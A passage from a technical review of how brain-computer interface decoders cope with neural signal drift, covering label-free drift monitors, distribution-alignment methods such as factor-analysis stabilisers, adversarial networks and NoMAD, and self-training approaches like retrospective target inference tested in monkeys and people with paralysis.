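| Preferred directions change by up to 0.8 radians (46 degrees) | Get worse | Stay steady |

Retraining compensated for the tuning change because the neurons still carried as much information as before. It could not recover information that the electrodes no longer picked up.

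The three types of decoder performed differently mainly when the changes were small. A recurrent network did best at first, followed by a Kalman filter, which combines the new neural data with a prediction from the cursor's previous movement. A simple linear decoder was usually worst. As the changes grew, the fixed recurrent network no longer outperformed the fixed Kalman filter. At the lowest firing rates, retraining the linear decoder gave worse results than not retraining it, probably because the new training data were mostly noise.

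Wan and colleagues call their ranges "relatively arbitrary", and their simulation had no user to correct the cursor, so the results can't show how soon a real user would lose control. They do give a reason to find out what has changed before retraining a decoder, since retraining won't help much if the signal itself is lost.

### Measuring drift without knowing the target

When someone writes an email with a BCI, the software has no information about which button they are aiming for, so it can't calculate the error in the cursor's direction. Pun and colleagues developed a method, MINDFUL, for finding signs of poor control in neural activity alone. It measures how much recent activity differs from activity recorded when control was good.

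The method starts with a reference period from the first session or two with a new decoder, during a task with known targets. It keeps only the 20-millisecond steps in which the cursor moved within 4 degrees of the right direction. After that, the method no longer needs the targets.

Next they reduce the data to nine numbers per step. Five are principal components, weighted combinations of the channels chosen to capture as much of the variation in the reference data as possible. The other four are the decoder's horizontal and vertical velocities at the current step and the previous step.

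They then collect these numbers over the latest 60 seconds and compare their distribution with the reference. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, calculated as if both distributions were bell-shaped. For a single feature, it is

D = ½ [s₁²/s₂² + (m₂ − m₁)²/s₂² − 1 + ln(s₂²/s₁²)]

Here m₁ and s₁ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the reference period, and m₂ and s₂ are those for the latest minute. If nothing has changed, D is 0. If only the mean changes, by one standard deviation, D is 0.5. If the mean stays the same but the standard deviation halves, as it might when a signal weakens, D is about 0.81. The full version also includes the correlations between the nine numbers, so the score can rise even if each number's mean and standard deviation stay the same.

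The 60-second window is a compromise. In a few seconds the user may make only one or two movements, so the score would mostly reflect the direction of those movements. A much longer window would delay the alarm.

Pun and colleagues tested MINDFUL on recordings from T5 and from T11, another man with a spinal cord injury. T11 used a fixed recurrent network in 15 sessions over 142 days, and T5 used a fixed linear decoder in six sessions over 28 days. T11's typical direction error was 27 degrees for the first three months, then rose to 88 degrees, almost as bad as moving at random. T5's error rose from 40 degrees in his first three sessions to 59 degrees in the last three.

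The score's correlation with these errors was 0.93 for T11 and 0.72 for T5. With the five neural components alone, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.59, so including the decoder's output helped T5 much more than T11. Scores were also higher between sessions in which the channels' tuning differed more, although the calculation used no information about tuning.

These correlations are strong but come from very few days. A new 60-second window started every second, so neighbouring windows shared nearly all their data. The result for T11 probably depends heavily on the contrast between three good months and the bad weeks that followed. Pun and colleagues also chose the window length and reference period by comparing correlations on these same recordings.

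MINDFUL was not tested as an actual alarm. Its score reached about 2.75 for T11 but only 0.9 for T5, so each user would need a different threshold. Both systems corrected constant offsets as they ran, so the tests provide little evidence of how well MINDFUL would detect a baseline shift.

### What such a monitor can miss

A score computed only from neural activity can't detect a change that leaves the distribution of that activity the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes this argument about automated risk decisions. If the distribution of inputs, P(x), stays the same, so does the distribution of anything calculated from x, even if the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(y|x), has changed completely. In the paper's tests, changing only P(y|x) did not change any of the monitoring measures at all.

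For example, suppose the cursor is rotated because every channel's preferred direction turned by 90 degrees overnight, and the user still tries to move it equally often in all directions. The mix of activity and the mix of decoded velocities both stay the same, as with the single channel whose preference turned from right to up. The score therefore doesn't rise, even though the cursor circles its target.

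In live use, the user would react, perhaps by pushing harder or pausing, and these reactions could raise the score. They may account for some of MINDFUL's success.

The drift in these two men also wasn't a pure rotation. On T11's first day, the two main patterns related to movement direction accounted for 50% of the variation in his average activity during the task, but by day 142 they accounted for only 4.4%. A rotation within the two patterns would have left that share roughly unchanged, so his activity must have moved into different patterns, which a distance between distributions can detect. MINDFUL's results therefore show that real drift can often be detected without labels, though the next change might not be.

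### When activity changes but control does not

A monitor can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. Suppose two channels each push the cursor to the right with a weight of 0.1. If one channel's firing rate rises by 5 spikes per second and the other's falls by 5, the effects cancel and the cursor moves exactly as before. But the neural activity has changed, so a monitoring score based on the channels can rise and trigger the alarm.

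*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) describes this as a general weakness of methods that monitor only a model's inputs. They detect even changes that don't affect the model's predictions, so they produce many false alarms. MINDFUL reduces the problem by including the decoder's output, but five of its nine numbers still describe neural activity.

The user's choice of activity can have the same effect. Someone scrolling through a long document mostly pushes down, so their mix of brain activity differs from that in a test with targets on all sides. When Pun and colleagues restricted the reference data to movements in one direction, scores rose and generally followed the errors less closely. Reference data from more varied use worked better. For T11, 16 minutes of ordinary computer use, such as web browsing, still gave scores that followed his later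 performance in the target task.

Brief technical faults also raise the score. In 34 of T11's 1,840 trials, the wireless link lost data or the recording contained implausibly large values, and the score jumped. Control was worse at those moments, but the relation between his brain activity and his intentions hadn't changed, so recalibration would have been the wrong response.

It is also unclear how to use MINDFUL with a decoder that keeps adapting. Neural activity may move further from the reference while the updates keep control good. Pun and colleagues suggest calculating the score after the adaptation step, but they tested only fixed decoders.

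Recent work on EEG shows how hard it is to use a drift monitor to decide when to update a decoder. *When Should Deployed BCI Decoders Adapt?* (2026) tested a rule that allowed an update only when the average of the features had moved far enough from a clean reference. Updating helped when the researchers mixed the channels artificially. Under natural changes between sessions, the rule never triggered, and the fixed decoders still reached average accuracies of 0.735 and 0.761 in two tests. Updating them anyway changed accuracy by +0.025 and −0.012, neither a reliable difference. Some people would still have benefited from an update, but the rule could not identify them.

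### Signs from the task and from the user's brain

Measures of task performance are closer to what matters to the user. The simplest is time to target, which in the rotation example doubles before the user misses a single target. Alcolea and colleagues also measured how much of the time the cursor was heading for the target, how much its path twisted, and how long it spent close to the target before settling. A long time near the target suggests trouble stopping, and a poor heading from the start suggests a problem with direction.

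Outside a test, these measures are harder to interpret. A slow movement towards a button may mean that the decoder has drifted, that the button is small, or that the user stopped to read. Corrections such as deleted letters or reversed clicks can be evidence of drift, but people also delete letters when they change their minds. A short test with known targets avoids this ambiguity but interrupts the user.

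Software could also detect the user's own response to an error, because the brain produces measurable activity when a device does something unexpected. EEG researchers distinguish responses to a failed outcome from responses to a movement that isn't going as expected, according to *Error detection and correction in intracortical brain–machine interfaces controlling two finger groups*. The second kind is more useful for a cursor, because the software may still have time to act.

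Gontier and colleagues looked for such signals in the motor cortex of four men with spinal cord injuries. They counted an error whenever the cursor was moving away from the target, and trained a classifier to recognise the brain activity that accompanied these errors, which it did better than chance in all four men. The activity changed at least 80 milliseconds before the cursor began to move away, perhaps because the men could see that it was about to miss.

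Three of them then used the classifier live. Whenever the classifier detected an error, the software cut the cursor's speed to 30%. One participant, P2, improved on every measure, nearly ten years after receiving his implant. Another, C2, hit more targets, but his paths were no straighter.

Gontier and colleagues found that the classifier could tell errors from correct movements in every direction, and that it worked no better on days when the errors were more concentrated in one direction. They checked this because the errors on any given day tended to go in one direction, and the classifier might have learned to recognise only that direction.

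The classifier has a more basic weakness as a drift detector. It needs known targets for training, and Gontier and colleagues had to recalibrate it every day, as they did the movement decoder. Its definition of an error also misses some bad control. With a 60-degree rotation, the cursor takes a long spiral path but gets closer to the target at every moment, so none of the movement counts as an error.

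## Can a decoder be realigned from brain activity alone?

MINDFUL can detect that brain activity has changed without information about targets, and software can use the same kind of comparison to try to undo the change. This approach, called distribution alignment, transforms the new activity until its statistics match those of the decoder's training data, then passes it to the old decoder. Most of the evidence that this works comes from monkeys, and much of it from stored recordings.

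### Correcting the average

The simplest version updates only the stored averages *m* in v = W(x − m). Each time new feature values *x* arrive, the software moves *m* slightly towards them:

m ← (1 − β)m + βx

The number β sets the speed of the correction. In the first section's example, a rise in one channel's baseline from 20 to 26 spikes per second pushed the cursor to the right at 0.6. With one update per second and a β of 0.01, the correction removes half of that push in 69 seconds and 91% in four minutes. This assumes that the user's movements in different directions cancel out over that time. If the user moves mostly one way for a long time, the correction starts to remove intended movement as well.

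Running mean correction repairs baseline shifts, such as the strong bias that Wilson and colleagues measured in T5's decoders. It should also work for the ECoG drift that Natraj and colleagues described, in which the patterns for different movements shifted together.

Software can also divide each feature by its recent standard deviation. If a channel's response to direction shrinks from 10 spikes per second to 5, the division restores the signal's original size but also enlarges the noise.

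Neither correction compensates for a change in preferred direction, which can leave a channel's average and standard deviation unchanged. Without known targets, the software has to compare channels with each other to find this change.

### A few shared patterns

Two channels tuned to rightward movement tend to rise and fall together. If one of them starts to rise and fall with the channels tuned to upward movement instead, its electrode has probably begun to pick up a different neuron. The software can detect this change without knowing where the user was aiming.

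With 96 channels there are 4,560 pairs to compare, but a few shared patterns describe much of the channels' activity, because neurons in motor cortex are connected and take part in the same movements. Each pattern is a set of weights for how strongly each channel's activity rises or falls when the pattern is active. At any moment, the recorded activity is roughly the average plus some amount of each pattern. Researchers call these amounts latent variables, and the low-dimensional space they occupy a neural manifold.

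Alignment assumes that the brain still produces these patterns and that each still corresponds to the same intention. The electrodes that work today must pick up enough neurons to reveal all the patterns. The user must also be doing roughly the same things as when the decoder was trained, or the statistics will differ for reasons unrelated to drift.

Some human evidence supports the first two assumptions. *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable* (Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings, made over 1,106 and 871 days, from two people who imagined reaching towards targets. The shared patterns of activity were stable over years once the researchers had aligned them across days. But the researchers used canonical correlation analysis, which lines up two recordings by matching moments from corresponding movements, so someone has to know which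 movements correspond. The result suggests that a good alignment exists, but not that software could find it from unlabelled activity.

### Finding the rotation from stable electrodes

The best-tested method in live use is the stabiliser that Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues (2020), in *Stabilization of a brain-computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces*, developed for cursor control. It finds the shared patterns by factor analysis, which models the activity on each day as

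x = Λz + μ + noise

The list *x* holds each channel's activity at a given moment, μ holds the channels' averages, and *z* holds how much of each shared pattern is present at that moment. Λ is a table with one row per channel and one column per pattern, and its entries (the loadings) give how strongly each channel takes part in each pattern. The noise is independent for each channel, so any correlation between channels must come from Λz.

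The software fits this model to the original data, which gives Λ₀, and again to the new day's data, which gives Λₖ. The two tables are not directly comparable, because factor analysis doesn't determine the axes of *z*. If Q is any rotation or reflection, then Λz = (ΛQ)(Qᵀz), where Qᵀ undoes Q, so a model with loadings ΛQ fits exactly as well as one with Λ. The first pattern from the original day may come out second on the new day, or as a mixture of several patterns.

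Electrodes that still record the same neurons can resolve this. Their loadings should be the same on both days, apart from the arbitrary turn. Using only the rows for those electrodes, the software finds the orthogonal table Q that minimises

‖Λ₀ − ΛₖQ‖

This is called a Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. A singular value decomposition factors ΛₖᵀΛ₀ into UDVᵀ, and the best Q is UVᵀ.

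In this example, A, B and C are three of many channels. The original decoder treats the first pattern as a command to move right and the second as a command to move up.

| Channel | Original loadings | New loadings as fitted | New loadings after applying Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, same neuron | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| B, same neuron | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| C, different neuron | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |

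A and B determine Q, which restores their original loadings. Applying the same Q to C shows that C used to belong to the "right" pattern and now belongs to the "up" pattern. The software then uses the new model to estimate *z* from the new activity, multiplies *z* by Qᵀ and passes the result to the old decoder. The cursor now correctly tends to move up when C fires.

The software also has to identify which electrodes are stable. To do this, it aligns the two tables, removes the electrodes whose loadings still differ most, and repeats until the remaining ones meet a preset criterion.

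Degenhart and colleagues tested the stabiliser in monkeys controlling a cursor live, under severe and abrupt changes in the recording. The monkeys regained proficient control under different kinds of instability and across multiple days. The stabiliser could outperform supervised recalibration. It also worked when the animals' activity contained little information about the cursor's direction, which would make it hard for software to guess the intended target. According to Nature Research's *Reporting Summary* (2019) for the study, there were two monkeys, and every session compared control with and without the stabiliser. The animals received no cue when the software switched between the two.

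### Two networks in competition

Factor analysis can correct only linear changes, but adversarial alignment uses neural networks, which can also learn nonlinear ones. A generator transforms the new day's activity, and a discriminator learns to distinguish the result from activity recorded on the original day. The generator learns to produce output that the discriminator can't tell apart from the original day's activity. After training, only the generator is needed, and its output goes to the old decoder.

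*Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time*, by Ma, Rizzoglio and colleagues (2023), compares two adversarial methods. In ADAN (Adversarial Domain Adaptation Network), the discriminator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses activity into a few numbers and reconstructs it. ADAN compares the reconstruction errors for transformed and original activity, and trains the generator to make their distributions match.

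Cycle-GAN works on all the channels without compressing them. It has a second generator, with its own discriminator, that converts activity from the original day into the style of the new day. Training penalises the two generators when activity passed through both comes back changed. This "cycle consistency" rules out many transformations that would match the two days by discarding information.

Ma and colleagues tested both versions, along with factor-analysis alignment, on the six monkeys' recordings described in the second section. They measured how much R² each method lost compared with a decoder retrained on the same day. One day after training, Cycle-GAN lost 0.02, ADAN 0.06 and factor-analysis alignment 0.11. All three lost more as more days passed after training.

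Those tests used only the periods when the animals were doing the task. Continuous recordings, which include pauses, are closer to home use, where nobody marks the beginning and end of each movement. In a test on one monkey's continuous recordings, the losses one day later were 0.05, 0.14 and 0.18. For the same monkey, accuracy levelled off after about 40 movements' worth of training data. Training took about two minutes for either network and 12 seconds for factor analysis. ADAN was also much more sensitive than Cycle-GAN to its training settings, which is a practical problem if nobody is there to adjust them.

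One electrode in these recordings was active on the original day but had lost its signal by day 95. Both networks generated the missing activity, matching the original responses in every direction. This helps an old decoder that depends on that electrode. But the generated activity can only come from what the other channels record, so software that checked only the aligned signals could classify a dead channel as working.

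### Aligning how activity unfolds

ADAN and Cycle-GAN treat each moment separately, so shuffling the order of the recording would not change the correction they learn. But activity in motor cortex follows fairly regular paths during a movement, and researchers call the rules that govern those paths the dynamics of the activity.

Karpowicz, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing brain-computer interfaces through alignment of latent dynamics*, use these rules in NoMAD (Nonlinear Manifold Alignment with Dynamics). They first train a recurrent network on one labelled session. One part of the network, the generator (unrelated to the generators in ADAN and Cycle-GAN), learns to produce sequences of internal states from which the network can predict both spikes and movement. A separate linear decoder then learns to turn those states into commands.

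On a later day, NoMAD freezes the recurrent network and the decoder. It trains a small alignment network at the input, together with the layers that connect the recurrent network to that day's channels. The training aims to make the generator's states match their original-day distribution and still predict the spikes that the electrodes record. To compare the distributions, NoMAD uses the same bell-shaped approximation and Kullback–Leibler divergence as MINDFUL, so it matches only the averages and covariances. At the outset, it also rescales every channel to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which deals with simple baseline shifts.

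Karpowicz and colleagues tested NoMAD on stored recordings from two monkeys. One controlled a cursor by pressing with its wrist, in 20 sessions over 95 days, and the other by moving a handle, in 12 sessions over 38 days. The researchers trained NoMAD on each session in turn and tested it on every other session from the same animal, counting any R² below 0 as a failure.

| Method | Wrist task, median R² | Failures in 380 pairs | Reaching task, median R² | Failures in 132 pairs |
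|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoMAD | 0.91 | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |
| ADAN | 0.65 | 0 | 0.29 | 15 |
| Factor-analysis alignment | 0.59 | 51 | 0.17 | 53 |
| No alignment | Below 0 | 223 | Below 0 | 78 |

Ma and colleagues dispute how much of this advantage comes from alignment. NoMAD's recurrent network also removes noise, and it beat ADAN even when training and test data came from the same day and needed no alignment. In the wrist task, that same-day lead was only about 0.06 (0.97 against 0.92), while the lead across days was 0.26. Better noise removal on the original day can't explain the whole across-day lead, although noise removal may matter more when the alignment is imperfect. ADAN and factor-analysis alignment may also have been at a disadvantage, because Karpowicz and colleagues used shorter time steps than the original tests of either method.

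Karpowicz and colleagues also ran a small human test, reanalysing two sessions in which T11 had controlled a cursor. The median R² was 0.32 without updates and 0.66 with NoMAD in one session, and 0.49 and 0.79 in the other. This test also used stored data, so T11 did not use NoMAD to control anything. Each test stayed within a single session, so the results provide no evidence about drift over weeks in people.

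The monkeys also repeated one well-practised task throughout. Karpowicz and colleagues warn that different behaviours may involve different patterns, and that learning a new skill may change the patterns. The team aligned every session to the same trusted one. Aligning each session to the one before gave worse results, probably because errors can build up with each alignment.

### Speech

Speech is harder to align than cursor movement. A cursor decoder has an intended velocity to learn from at every time step, but a speech decoder's training data gives only the sentence the person was trying to say, not exactly when each sound was supposed to begin.

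*ALIGN* (Zhang, Sabatini and colleagues, 2026) addresses this during the decoder's initial training, using labelled sentences from earlier sessions and unlabelled activity from later ones. An encoder network turns the activity into an internal representation, from which one classifier predicts speech sounds. A second classifier learns to tell each earlier session apart from the later ones. The software then adjusts the encoder to make the sounds easier to recognise and the sessions harder to tell apart. If this works, the representation keeps information about what the person was saying but not about when the recording was made. Zhang and colleagues also stretch and compress the training examples in time, because people attempt the same sentence at different speeds.

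They tested ALIGN on stored recordings from T15 and from T12, another person with ALS. T12's data covered 24 sessions over about four months, and T15's covered 45 sessions over about 20 months. On sessions not used in training, ALIGN made fewer errors than the comparison decoders in both speech sounds and words. The method has a built-in risk if people say different things in different sessions. A session full of medical vocabulary, for instance, is recognisable partly by its words, so removing the signals that identify the session could also remove some of the information about speech.

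### Training a decoder to tolerate drift

Engineers can reduce or avoid daily correction of the recorded activity by training a decoder on many kinds of drift. In *Making brain-machine interfaces robust to future neural variability*, Sussillo, Stavisky and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on months of past recordings from each of two monkeys, R and L. They randomly raised or lowered the firing rates in the training data so that the network would not rely too heavily on any one channel. The network's inputs could change its internal connections, which in effect let it store different rules for different recording conditions.

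Both monkeys then used the decoder live. In one experiment, the researchers set the most informative electrodes to zero without marking them as missing in the decoder's input. Performance fell little until more than three electrodes were missing for monkey R, or more than five for monkey L. Averaged over all the tests with missing electrodes, the monkeys hit 52% and 92% more targets per minute than with a Kalman filter calibrated that day. The artificial changes in firing rate were important for this result because the old recordings contained no examples of those electrodes failing.

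In another experiment, Sussillo and colleagues left the most recent months out of the training data. A Kalman filter trained on the last day before the gap failed completely in 10 of 12 sessions, while the recurrent network remained usable in all 12. A Kalman filter trained on the same long history as the network worked on some days and failed on others, because a linear decoder can only learn an average of the different conditions. The network's robustness did not appear to reduce its performance under normal conditions. With normal electrodes and recent data, the monkeys reached targets 7% and 11% faster with the network than with the Kalman filter.

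This approach needs a lot of data. One offline test used 154 days of recordings from monkey R and 250 from monkey L, which no new user of an implant could supply.

A less demanding way to make decoding robust is to keep several decoders ready. In *Dynamic Ensemble Modeling Approach to Nonstationary Neural Decoding in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2019), Qi, Liu and colleagues trained 20 models on short recordings from rats pressing a lever. Each model ignored a different random selection of neurons and had slightly altered weights. The software continually gave more influence to the models that best predicted the incoming activity. When the researchers added noise to one neuron, models that used it lost influence and a model that ignored it took over. This approach helps with faults that resemble one of the stored variations, but the tests covered only a few minutes of data.

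In more recent work, researchers pretrain large networks on many sessions and then adapt them to a new day with very little data. FALCON is a public benchmark for this. *NeuroLens* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on one FALCON task, predicting a monkey's finger movements from Utah array recordings. Researchers can train on labelled data from four earlier days. For the four test days, they may use no data, the brain activity from the first 10% of each session, or that activity together with the movements.

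| Data from the test day | Method | R² |
|---|---|---|
| None | Linear decoder | 0.06 |
| None | NeuroLens | 0.16 |
| Activity only | NoMAD | 0.20 |
| Activity only | Cycle-GAN | 0.22 |
| Activity only | SPINT | 0.26 |
| Activity only | NeuroLens | 0.44 |
| Activity and movements | NDT3 | 0.48 |
| Activity and movements | NeuroLens | 0.53 |

SPINT and NDT3 are both pretrained transformers. SPINT treats the channels as an unordered set, so it can accept a different population of neurons without retraining. NeuroLens is trained to predict its own future internal states, which favors lasting regularities over the details of a particular recording. It adapts to a new day by computing statistics of the channels' activity, without changing its trained weights.

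NeuroLens raised R² from 0.16 to 0.44 with unlabelled activity, which shows that such data can help a great deal, though labels improved the result further. Scores varied considerably across the four test days, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 for most methods. NoMAD scored 0.20, far below the 0.91 and 0.78 in its original tests, which used other tasks and much more data from each new day. It scored about the same as Cycle-GAN on this benchmark, which gives some support to Ma and colleagues' doubts about NoMAD's alignment method.

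Lyu and colleagues also decoded attempted speech from T12 and T15 on later days, but they retrained the whole network on labelled sentences from those days. Adapting NeuroLens without labels therefore remains untested for human speech.

### A perfect match with the wrong meaning

Every method that matches distributions has a basic limit, which a simple example makes clear. Suppose a user moves a cursor to eight evenly spaced targets and chooses each one equally often. Two shared patterns carry the direction, and a movement at angle θ produces the amounts

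z = (cos θ, sin θ)

When plotted on a plane, the activity forms eight equal clusters, spaced 45 degrees apart around a circle. The recorded neurons change overnight, and the software searches for the rotation that matches today's clusters to the original ones. The correct rotation matches them perfectly, but so does the correct rotation plus 45 degrees, which moves each cluster onto its neighbour. With the extra 45 degrees, activity for "right" lands where "upper right" used to be, and every command is 45 degrees off. Because both matches are perfect, more data or a better network wouldn't help distinguish them, which statisticians call an identifiability problem.

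Eight rotations match equally well, and seven of them are wrong. If the user keeps aiming straight at the target, the two that are off by 45 degrees only slow the cursor's approach, while the other five prevent it from reaching the target. Eight mirror images also match, including one that swaps left and right but leaves up and down correct.

Matching only the average and the covariance, as NoMAD does, would constrain the alignment even less here, because both stay the same if the clusters turn by any angle, such as 20 degrees. Cycle consistency doesn't help either, since one generator can turn the activity by 45 degrees and the other can turn it back.

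Karpowicz and colleagues point out that an earlier method, which searched through possible rotations, fails when movements are symmetric. Yet both of their own monkeys used eight evenly spaced targets, and NoMAD had no failures in 512 pairs of sessions. If a decoder's only error is a rotation by an angle θ, its R² is 2 cos θ − 1, which is 0.41 at 45 degrees and −1 at 90. A 90-degree error would therefore have counted as a failure. The median scores of 0.91 and 0.78 are also too high for the typical alignment to have been off by 45 degrees, so the real recordings must have contained something that distinguished the right direction from the others.

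Stable electrodes are the clearest way to identify the correct rotation. If a channel still records the same neuron, and that neuron still prefers rightward movement, only one of the eight rotations fits. Degenhart and colleagues' stabiliser calculates its rotation from the electrodes' loadings, so it would work even if the eight clusters were perfectly symmetric. It fails if too few electrodes stay the same, or if the software selects the wrong ones as stable.

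Real activity is also less regular than the example. Movements in different directions use different muscles, and an array may happen to record more neurons tuned to one direction than to another. As a result, the clusters differ in size, shape and spacing, and rotating them by 45 degrees no longer gives a perfect match.

Uneven use of the targets can also break the symmetry, but only if the targets are used in the same proportions on both days. Suppose half of the user's movements went right during calibration, and the rest were spread evenly over the other seven directions. Today the user is scrolling through a document, and half of the movements go up. The best match now turns "up" into "right", and every command is wrong by 90 degrees. Laboratory tasks avoid this error because the computer chooses the targets, but at home the user chooses them.

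The way activity changes over time provides further evidence about which rotation is correct if the path it takes has a different shape for each direction. A rotation that puts every cluster in a plausible place may then still produce sequences that the frozen network can't reproduce. But if the path for each direction were a rotated copy of the path for the next, the same eight rotations would remain possible.

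The result can also depend on where the alignment starts. An alignment that starts from yesterday's correction and changes it gradually tends to settle on the nearest match. In the example, the nearest match is the right one as long as the activity has turned by less than 22.5 degrees since the last update.

Knowing the target of one movement is enough to choose among the eight rotations, and knowing the target of a second, in a direction that is neither the same nor opposite, rules out the mirror images. The software may not need a prompted task to learn these targets, because what a user does with a computer often shows where they were trying to go.

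## Can a decoder retrain itself on what the user probably meant?

When someone clicks a button, they had probably been trying to move the cursor towards it for the previous second or two. When a decoder writes "I am very hungty", the user probably meant "hungry". In both cases, software can guess the intention afterwards and use that guess as a training label. Researchers call this guess a pseudo-label. In self-training, a decoder learns from pseudo-labels derived from its own output.

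Distribution alignment relies on the statistics of brain activity, P(x). Self-training also uses some knowledge of P(y), or what people are likely to want. Users move towards things they can select, and their sentences follow the patterns of language. A decoder can use this knowledge to detect an alignment that is off by 45 degrees, because the user will correct the cursor's path until it reaches a button.

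### A short list of possible movements

Labels are easiest to guess when the user has only a few options. In *Self-recalibrating classifiers for intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, Bishop, Chestek and colleagues (2014) studied a decoder that picks one of seven reaching directions. They wanted to spare users a daily calibration, which they compared to calibrating a phone's touch screen every morning.

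They used recordings from two monkeys, made on 41 days for one and 36 for the other. For each reach, they counted the spikes on every electrode during a quarter of a second. An electrode's average counts for the seven directions tended to rise and fall together from one day to the next, so the researchers modelled them as

μⱼ = b + oⱼ

Here μⱼ is the electrode's average count for reaches in direction j. The base value b changes from day to day, while the offset oⱼ for each direction stays fixed. The software starts the day with a rough estimate of b and improves it after every reach.

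Suppose one electrode used to average 12 spikes for a reach to the right and 4 for a reach to the left. Today it records 15, and the other electrodes strongly suggest that the monkey reached right. The software raises its estimate of b by up to 3. This one guessed label improves the decoder for all seven directions. For example, the expected count for a reach to the left rises to as much as 7, although the monkey hasn't reached left yet.

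A classifier that was never retrained was more than 10% less accurate than one retrained every day, although it didn't get steadily worse. The self-recalibrating versions were about 15% more accurate than the one that was never retrained, and nearly as accurate as the one retrained daily. All of these tests used stored data. Because the offsets are fixed, the method can follow a baseline shift but not a change in preferred direction.

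*GALA* (Forest, Lioi and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of options in a similar way to identify, from EEG, which of 200 images a person is looking at. Current methods get more than 80% right for people in their training data, but only about 32% for someone new. GALA recalibrates on the new person's unlabelled EEG together with the list of possible images. The list limits what the activity can mean, though it doesn't reveal which image the person saw at any moment.

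### Working backwards from a selection

A cursor can go anywhere on a screen, so there is no short list of possible movements. But each click marks where one movement ended. Retrospective target inference, which researchers introduced in 2015 for typing with a BCI, assumes the user was aiming at that spot and labels the movement before the click accordingly.

In the procedure Wilson and colleagues describe, the software treats the cursor's position at each selection as the intended target. It assumes that the user was trying to move straight to that target throughout a fixed period before the click, then refits the decoder to these inferred directions.

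To remove doubtful labels, the software drops moments when the cursor was moving away from the inferred target or was very close to it, and moments just before the click. If the period reaches back into the previous movement, the earlier labels stay as they were.

The cursor's distance from the click affects how accurate each label is, because a click rarely lands exactly where the user was aiming. If it lands 50 pixels to one side, the inferred direction is wrong by about 6 degrees for a cursor 500 pixels away and by about 27 degrees for one 100 pixels away. A slightly misplaced click therefore does little harm to the labels from the start of the movement, but a click on the wrong button makes all of them wrong.

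An earlier team used this method to keep one person's cursor control stable for 30 days, according to Wilson and colleagues. Its main limitation is that it learns only from selections. Someone who hovers over a drop-down menu or reads a web page produces few of them, and so does someone whose control is poor. In simulations, the method got much worse when the neural signal was weak, because the simulated user completed too few selections. (T5's typical signal was more than twice as strong as the level at which this happened.)

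### Inferring the target from the whole path

If a cursor moves steadily towards the top right corner, the user probably wants something there, whether or not they click. Wilson and colleagues developed PRI-T (probabilistic retrospective inference of targets), a method that learns from such movements. It uses a hidden Markov model, which estimates a sequence of hidden states from a sequence of observations. Here the hidden state is the user's target at each moment, and the observations are the cursor's position and velocity.

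The software divides the screen into a 20-by-20 grid and treats each of the 400 squares as a possible target, so it doesn't need the locations of the buttons. Every 20 milliseconds, it assigns a probability of 0.999 to the target staying in the same square and divides the remaining 0.001 equally among the other 399. A switch to any particular square is therefore about 400,000 times less probable than no switch, so a brief wobble doesn't register as a new target.

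Next, the software compares the cursor's movement with the direction of each square:

P(θ) = e^(κ cos θ) / Z

θ is the angle between the cursor's velocity and a straight line to the square, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The most likely angle is zero, which means that the cursor is heading straight for the target. The number κ sets how strongly the model expects this. It is high when the cursor is far away and falls towards zero nearby, where a small change in position can change the angle a great deal.

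Suppose κ is 1 and the cursor has been heading for square A. It then turns and moves at 90 degrees to the direction of A but within 10 degrees of the direction of square B. Each 20-millisecond step now favours B over A by a factor of about 2.7. After 14 steps, or 0.28 seconds, this evidence outweighs the assumed odds of 400,000 to 1 against a switch.

The software does this calculation for a whole recording at once. It uses the Viterbi algorithm, a standard search method, to find the most likely sequence of targets, so a later movement can show which target an earlier one was aimed at. In the example, the model can place the switch at the moment the cursor turned, even though the evidence took 14 steps to build up.

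The model also calculates how probable each square is at each moment. PRI-T takes the highest of these probabilities and squares it to get a weight *w*. A moment with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81, while one with a probability of 0.3 gets only 0.09. Finally, the software finds the decoder weights D that minimise

Σ w ‖ŷ − Dx‖²

Here x is the brain activity at one moment and ŷ is the inferred intention, an arrow from the cursor to the most likely target. The regression is the same as in ordinary calibration, except that the intentions are guesses and uncertain guesses get less weight.

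PRI-T makes its guesses from the cursor alone, so it should work with any type of cursor decoder, and in principle with ECoG or EEG. In live use, the user's corrections steer the cursor back towards the target, so the labels can be more accurate than the decoder that produced the movement.

Stored recordings lack these corrections. When Wilson and colleagues trained a decoder on one of T5's old sessions and updated it for another, PRI-T failed if the tuning had changed by about 90 degrees. So did the factor-analysis stabiliser and ADAN. On 239 easier pairs of sessions, all three reached about 90% of the score of a decoder retrained with known targets. Averaging the outputs of PRI-T and the stabiliser raised this to 96%, which suggests that the two methods make partly different mistakes. (Over two simulated months of repeated updates, PRI-T did better than the stabiliser.)

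### PRI-T with two users

Wilson and colleagues then had T5 use PRI-T live for a month. Targets appeared at random positions, and he selected each one by holding the cursor on it for half a second. After the first day, the software never used the true targets for training. Within each session, T5 alternated between PRI-T, the factor-analysis stabiliser and a fixed decoder that corrected only its constant bias. PRI-T updated its decoder after every four-minute block and carried the updates over to the next session.

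PRI-T consistently gave T5 the best control, and its lead was largest when his tuning had shifted most since the first day. The stabiliser was erratic and often no better than the fixed decoder, for example on day 12. At the start of each session, the researchers recorded T5 without feedback so they could compare the decoders without the effect of his corrections. In the second week, the correlation between decoder output and the true direction was on average 0.14 higher for PRI-T than for the stabiliser.

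By day 28, T5's neural activity had partly returned to its first-day pattern. This helped the fixed decoder recover, and it would also have helped the stabiliser, which always aligned new activity to the first day. In the day 28 recording without feedback, the stabiliser now did about as well as PRI-T, and both beat the fixed decoder. Day 28 was therefore an easier test of PRI-T than days 12 and 14, even though it came later, because T5's activity was closer to its starting point.

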